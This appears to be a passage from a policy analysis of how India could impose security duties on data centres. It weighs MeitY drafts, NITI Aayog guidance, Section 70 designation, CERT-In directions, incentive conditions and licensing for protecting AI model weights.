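MeitY has since restarted work on a data centre policy. Its secretary chaired an industry consultation on a "National Data Centre Policy 2025" on 5 August 2025, according to NeGD, the ministry's e-governance division. A newer draft offers developers a tax exemption of up to 20 years if they meet certain targets, according to Aryan's *Govt proposes tax exemption of up to 20 years*. The targets cover capacity, energy efficiency and jobs, but not security.

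On 14 October 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, said India was rolling out a data centre policy, but he did not say what it would cover or when it would appear, according to Business Standard's *Govt to roll out data centre policy as concerns grow* (2026). His main concern was that data centres might raise other people's electricity bills. Residents of Mumbai and Visakhapatnam had protested about how much power and water planned Amazon and Google sites would use, so power and water may well dominate the policy.

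NITI Aayog released its framework for the states on the same day. It says data centres "must be treated as strategic infrastructure" and that common standards and guidance from the central government could help (Rediff, *Why NITI Aayog Wants Data Centres Treated As Strategic Infrastructure*, 2026). It recommends checks on matters such as grid capacity and long-term water supply (Outlook India, *Why NITI Aayog Wants States to Check Power, Water*, 2026). Prokerala lists MeitY, the power ministry and the industry department among the contributors, but not the home ministry or NCIIPC.

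The framework is a tool to help states make decisions, so it imposes no security duty on operators. But it calls for a decommissioning plan for each site, which a state could use to require an operator to destroy old drives that might still hold model weights.

State policies mostly aim to attract investment. Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) notes that India has no binding national framework and that states have taken the lead. Sen's list of the main features of six state policies includes cheap power, cheap land and faster approvals, but no security duties. Tamil Nadu, Telangana and Uttar Pradesh exempt data centres from inspections under several labour laws. Karnataka's new policy for 2026 to 2031 focuses on water and energy, according to Kava and Karunakaran's *Karnataka's new data centre policy puts water, energy in focus*.

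The proposal closest to a working security rule is a certification scheme drafted by MeitY's testing directorate. It covers land use, power and security, and would rely on outside auditors for the security part, according to Outlook Business' *Government to Press Ahead with India-Specific Data-Centre Certification Despite Industry Pushback*. Officials had not decided whether certification would be compulsory. A compulsory scheme could fill much of the gap on physical security, but it would cover model weights only if the auditors examined tenants' systems as well as the building.

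India's national cyber security strategy is also unfinished. The National Security Council Secretariat drafted it in 2021, according to a ministerial answer in the Parliament Digital Library. It was meant to build on the published policy, which dates from 2013. Karthikeyan, in *The status of India's National Cyber Security Strategy*, reported that the government had yet to implement the new strategy. When an MP asked in July 2024 about the need for a new policy, the government replied with a list of existing measures and bodies (Rajya Sabha, *Need for a New National Cybersecurity Policy*, 2024). A strategy could set priorities for AI infrastructure, but the government would still need a law, a direction or a contract to bind the campus operator.

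### The case for separate rules

Supporters of new rules can point out that designation depends entirely on officials choosing to act. *Neural Data as Critical National*, a paper from the defence think tank USI of India, makes this argument about recordings of brain activity, another new kind of asset. It says the organisations that hold this data do not belong to any sector NCIIPC recognises, so a theft from a defence laboratory could fall into a legal gap. AI developers are in a similar position.

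Officials could add AI developers without changing the Act, because section 70 does not limit the government to a list of sectors. The test is how a computer's failure would affect the country. But no official has to add them by any particular date, so the operator in Chennai can plan its site on the assumption that nobody will.

There is also a military argument. CAPSS (2026), another Indian defence think tank, describes the use of Anthropic's Claude models alongside a Palantir system in the Iran conflict, and argues that this makes protecting the data centres that train and run such models strategically important. Protecting only the clusters that do military work, such as the separate one the government is already building for strategic uses, may not be enough. Claude is a commercial model, and officials may not know during a training run that the armed forces will later rely on the result.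 By the time they do, someone may already have copied or tampered with the model.

IndiaAIStack's *India's Datacentre Boom Is a Sovereign Infrastructure Moment* (2026), a policy brief from a group of practitioners, comes closest to addressing the protection of model weights. It argues that India controls the land and buildings well but does not govern the "control plane", the software that administrators use to manage servers, change settings and decide who has access. At the campus, anyone who took over the control plane could probably reach the developer's weights without entering the building.

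"Ungoverned" is an exaggeration, since operators must keep logs for CERT-In and unauthorised copying is already an offence. The group worries mainly about foreign control, which is a different problem from theft. An Indian-owned control plane with a weak password would still be easy to steal from. Even so, the brief is right that neither the location of the servers nor the government's approval of a cloud provider settles who can access a customer's model. The group also sensibly argues that India should write the rules before it builds the infrastructure.

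The consultancy EY makes a broader case in *India's data centers need policy coherence as much as capacity*, arguing that India needs baseline requirements for reliability, security and transparency because data centres now support finance, AI and public services. A direct duty on suppliers would protect both large and small banks. A large bank can probably already demand these things in its contracts, at least from the operator in Chennai. But a small bank will struggle to change the standard terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Sen reports have 87% of the market for rented cloud servers and storage.

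### The case against

Section 70 is the obvious alternative to a new law. According to Chambers, designation depends on how critical a system's function is, not on its owner's size, turnover or corporate structure. Private ownership of the campus would therefore not prevent designation. If an outage of the bank's fraud checks would have national consequences, the government could already protect the servers that run them.

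It would have much more difficulty with the other 90 MW, because neither an interrupted training run nor a copied weights file fits the statutory test well. The operator could end up with a security operations centre that monitors only a tenth of its capacity and leaves out the model weights, the most valuable file on the campus. Section 70 is a good reason not to write new rules for the bank's service, but it does little to justify having no new rules for the weights.

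Industry's main complaint is duplication. Nasscom and several operators told the government that the draft certification scheme would repeat international standards and make companies pay to comply twice, according to Outlook Business. They also said it treated every kind of data centre alike. Nasscom wants a voluntary scheme with tiers based on risk, which would recognise certificates that operators already hold. Officials reply that a single national framework would simplify the differing state rules and strengthen security.

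Nasscom is right about existing certificates, and Singapore has agreed to accept them where possible. India could also copy Singapore's incident reporting system, in which a company sends one report that regulators share. But a voluntary scheme would mostly attract operators that already take security seriously. The duplication argument is also weaker for model weights, because India has no general duty to secure them that a new rule would duplicate.

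Another objection is that AI training can stop without hurting the public. Singapore's law reflects this view by excluding data centres that a company uses only for itself. The British minister who said "We regulate only where we must" was similarly defending rules limited to essential services. The objection is persuasive for outages, since the developer would bear most of the loss and can decide how many generators that risk justifies.

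The objection does not hold for theft and tampering, which can harm people who never used the campus. Indian rules could therefore treat the two halves of the site differently. The bank's servers need backup power and a second site, while the training cluster needs tight control over who can copy or change its files. That control costs far less than generators able to supply 90 MW.

Any definition of "AI infrastructure" will also become outdated, and MeitY has already had this problem. In *India to Update Data Centre Policies for AI Consumption*, Bhushan (2025) reports that the ministry was still working on its certification framework when the growth of AI forced it to reconsider the physical requirements. AI sites reportedly needed five times the power and ten times the water of conventional ones. Biswajeet Mahapatra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bhushan that this was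 a reason to write specific standards, because facilities without them could become unstable or be breached.

A law can state a lasting duty, such as protecting unreleased weights against theft, and leave the numbers to a schedule that ministers can update. Singapore and Britain both keep such details out of the main text of their laws. The government would have to review the schedule regularly, though, and India's unfinished cyber strategy suggests it might not.

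The last objection is cost. By Sen's averages, construction costs $7 per watt in India, $10 in the United States, $11 in Britain and $6 in China. If new rules added 10%, a generous estimate, the campus would cost another $70 million but would still be much cheaper than an American one. India also competes with countries in South-East Asia, over which its cost advantage may be smaller.

Delay may matter more than the price of fences. According to Outlook Business, operators complain that a project that should take one year often takes three or more in India because of the many approvals. A security rule would add to this delay if it required another permit, but not if officials checked compliance by inspection after construction had begun.

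Some of the industry also wants the government to treat AI infrastructure as essential. Sunil Gupta, the chief executive of Yotta, said India should declare digital infrastructure "the most essential commodity", according to Telecomlive's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Companies that ask for this status because the country depends on them have little basis for objecting to every duty that comes with it.

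### Five routes to a binding duty

The government could impose duties on the campus in five ways, and three of them need no new Act.

| Route | What it would reach at the campus | Likely speed | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify sites one by one | The bank's service, and the training cluster only on a generous reading | Months for each notice | Section 70 of the Information Technology Act |
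| CERT-In directions for large clusters | All the computer systems, but hardly the fences or generators | A few months | Section 70B of the same Act |
| Conditions on subsidies and tax breaks | Whichever company takes the benefit | Quick for new contracts, slower for tax breaks | Contracts, incentive schemes and tax law |
| A capacity threshold | The whole site, automatically | Probably years | A new Act or an amendment |
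| Operator licences | The whole site, before it opens | Probably years | A new Act |

Notification is the best route for the bank's service, because the government can copy its existing notices for bank systems. It works badly for a whole industry, because the notices for banks took years even though the banks had a regulator to propose them.

CERT-In could issue a second set of directions for clusters above a computing power threshold, such as the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. These could require a register of every copy of the model weights, two people's approval for each new copy, a cap on outgoing data, and logs kept for more than 180 days. Most of the 2022 duties took effect 60 days after CERT-In issued them, without a vote in Parliament. The existing penalty would apply to the new directions.

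By law, CERT-In may give directions only to carry out its functions, which concern cyber incidents and how to prevent and respond to them. A cap on outgoing data fits that purpose fairly well, but a minimum distance between the campus and its backup site does not. An operator might challenge even the rules on weights, arguing that CERT-In can recommend security practices in its guidelines but cannot require them. CERT-In would also need enough inspectors to check whether operators comply.

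**Conditions on public benefits.** Attaching security conditions to public benefits would suit the way India already treats data centres. CyberPeace's *Navigating the Resource Costs of India’s AI Infrastructure* describes the country's approach as "fundamentally facilitative", with the state using tax breaks and other incentives to encourage private investment. The largest of these is the tax holiday in the Union Budget for 2026–27. According to EY, it runs until 2047 and covers eligible foreign cloud providers that use Indian data centres for their global operations. A security condition attached to it could last for two decades, and losing the tax holiday would cost a large cloud company far more than CERT-In's maximum fine.

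The tax holiday would be less useful at the Chennai campus. The operator is Indian, so the holiday isn't meant for it, and the foreign developer is training a model rather than selling cloud services, so perhaps neither has a tax holiday to lose. The 20-year exemption in MeitY's draft policy would fit better, because it would go to the company that builds the site. MeitY could add security to the three targets already in the draft. States could also attach security conditions to their discounts on land and electricity, although a company might then choose the state with the least demanding conditions.

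The government would also have to move quickly. EY says the tax holiday is meant to give investors long-term certainty, so new conditions would be hard to justify once companies had built their sites relying on the old ones.

Rules with a 10 MW capacity threshold would cover the whole campus without anyone having to assess the bank or the developer, and they could require fire barriers and backup power as well as computer security. Section 70 lets officials declare computer resources protected, so Parliament would probably have to create a new power to regulate buildings by capacity. Singapore passed its law about two and a half years after first raising the idea. The British government introduced its Bill in November 2025, but it had not passed by early December 2026.

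The drafters would also need to define "site" carefully. Sen gives the capacity of India's largest data centre in June 2025 as 5.8 MW, which is hard to reconcile with a national total of about 1.2 GW. The figure refers to one phase of a Yotta building, so it probably leaves out most of the facility. If the law counted each phase separately, an operator could build 100 MW in 9 MW phases without reaching the threshold.

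Only a licence would let officials stop an unsuitable operator before it received any customer's model weights. It could also let them check who owns the campus, which matters if a hostile state might buy a stake. But operators already wait years for approvals, and EY, which supports minimum standards, says such standards need not mean "a licensing-heavy regime". India could get much of the benefit by requiring large operators to register and submit an outside audit before they accept customers, while letting them build without waiting for a licence.
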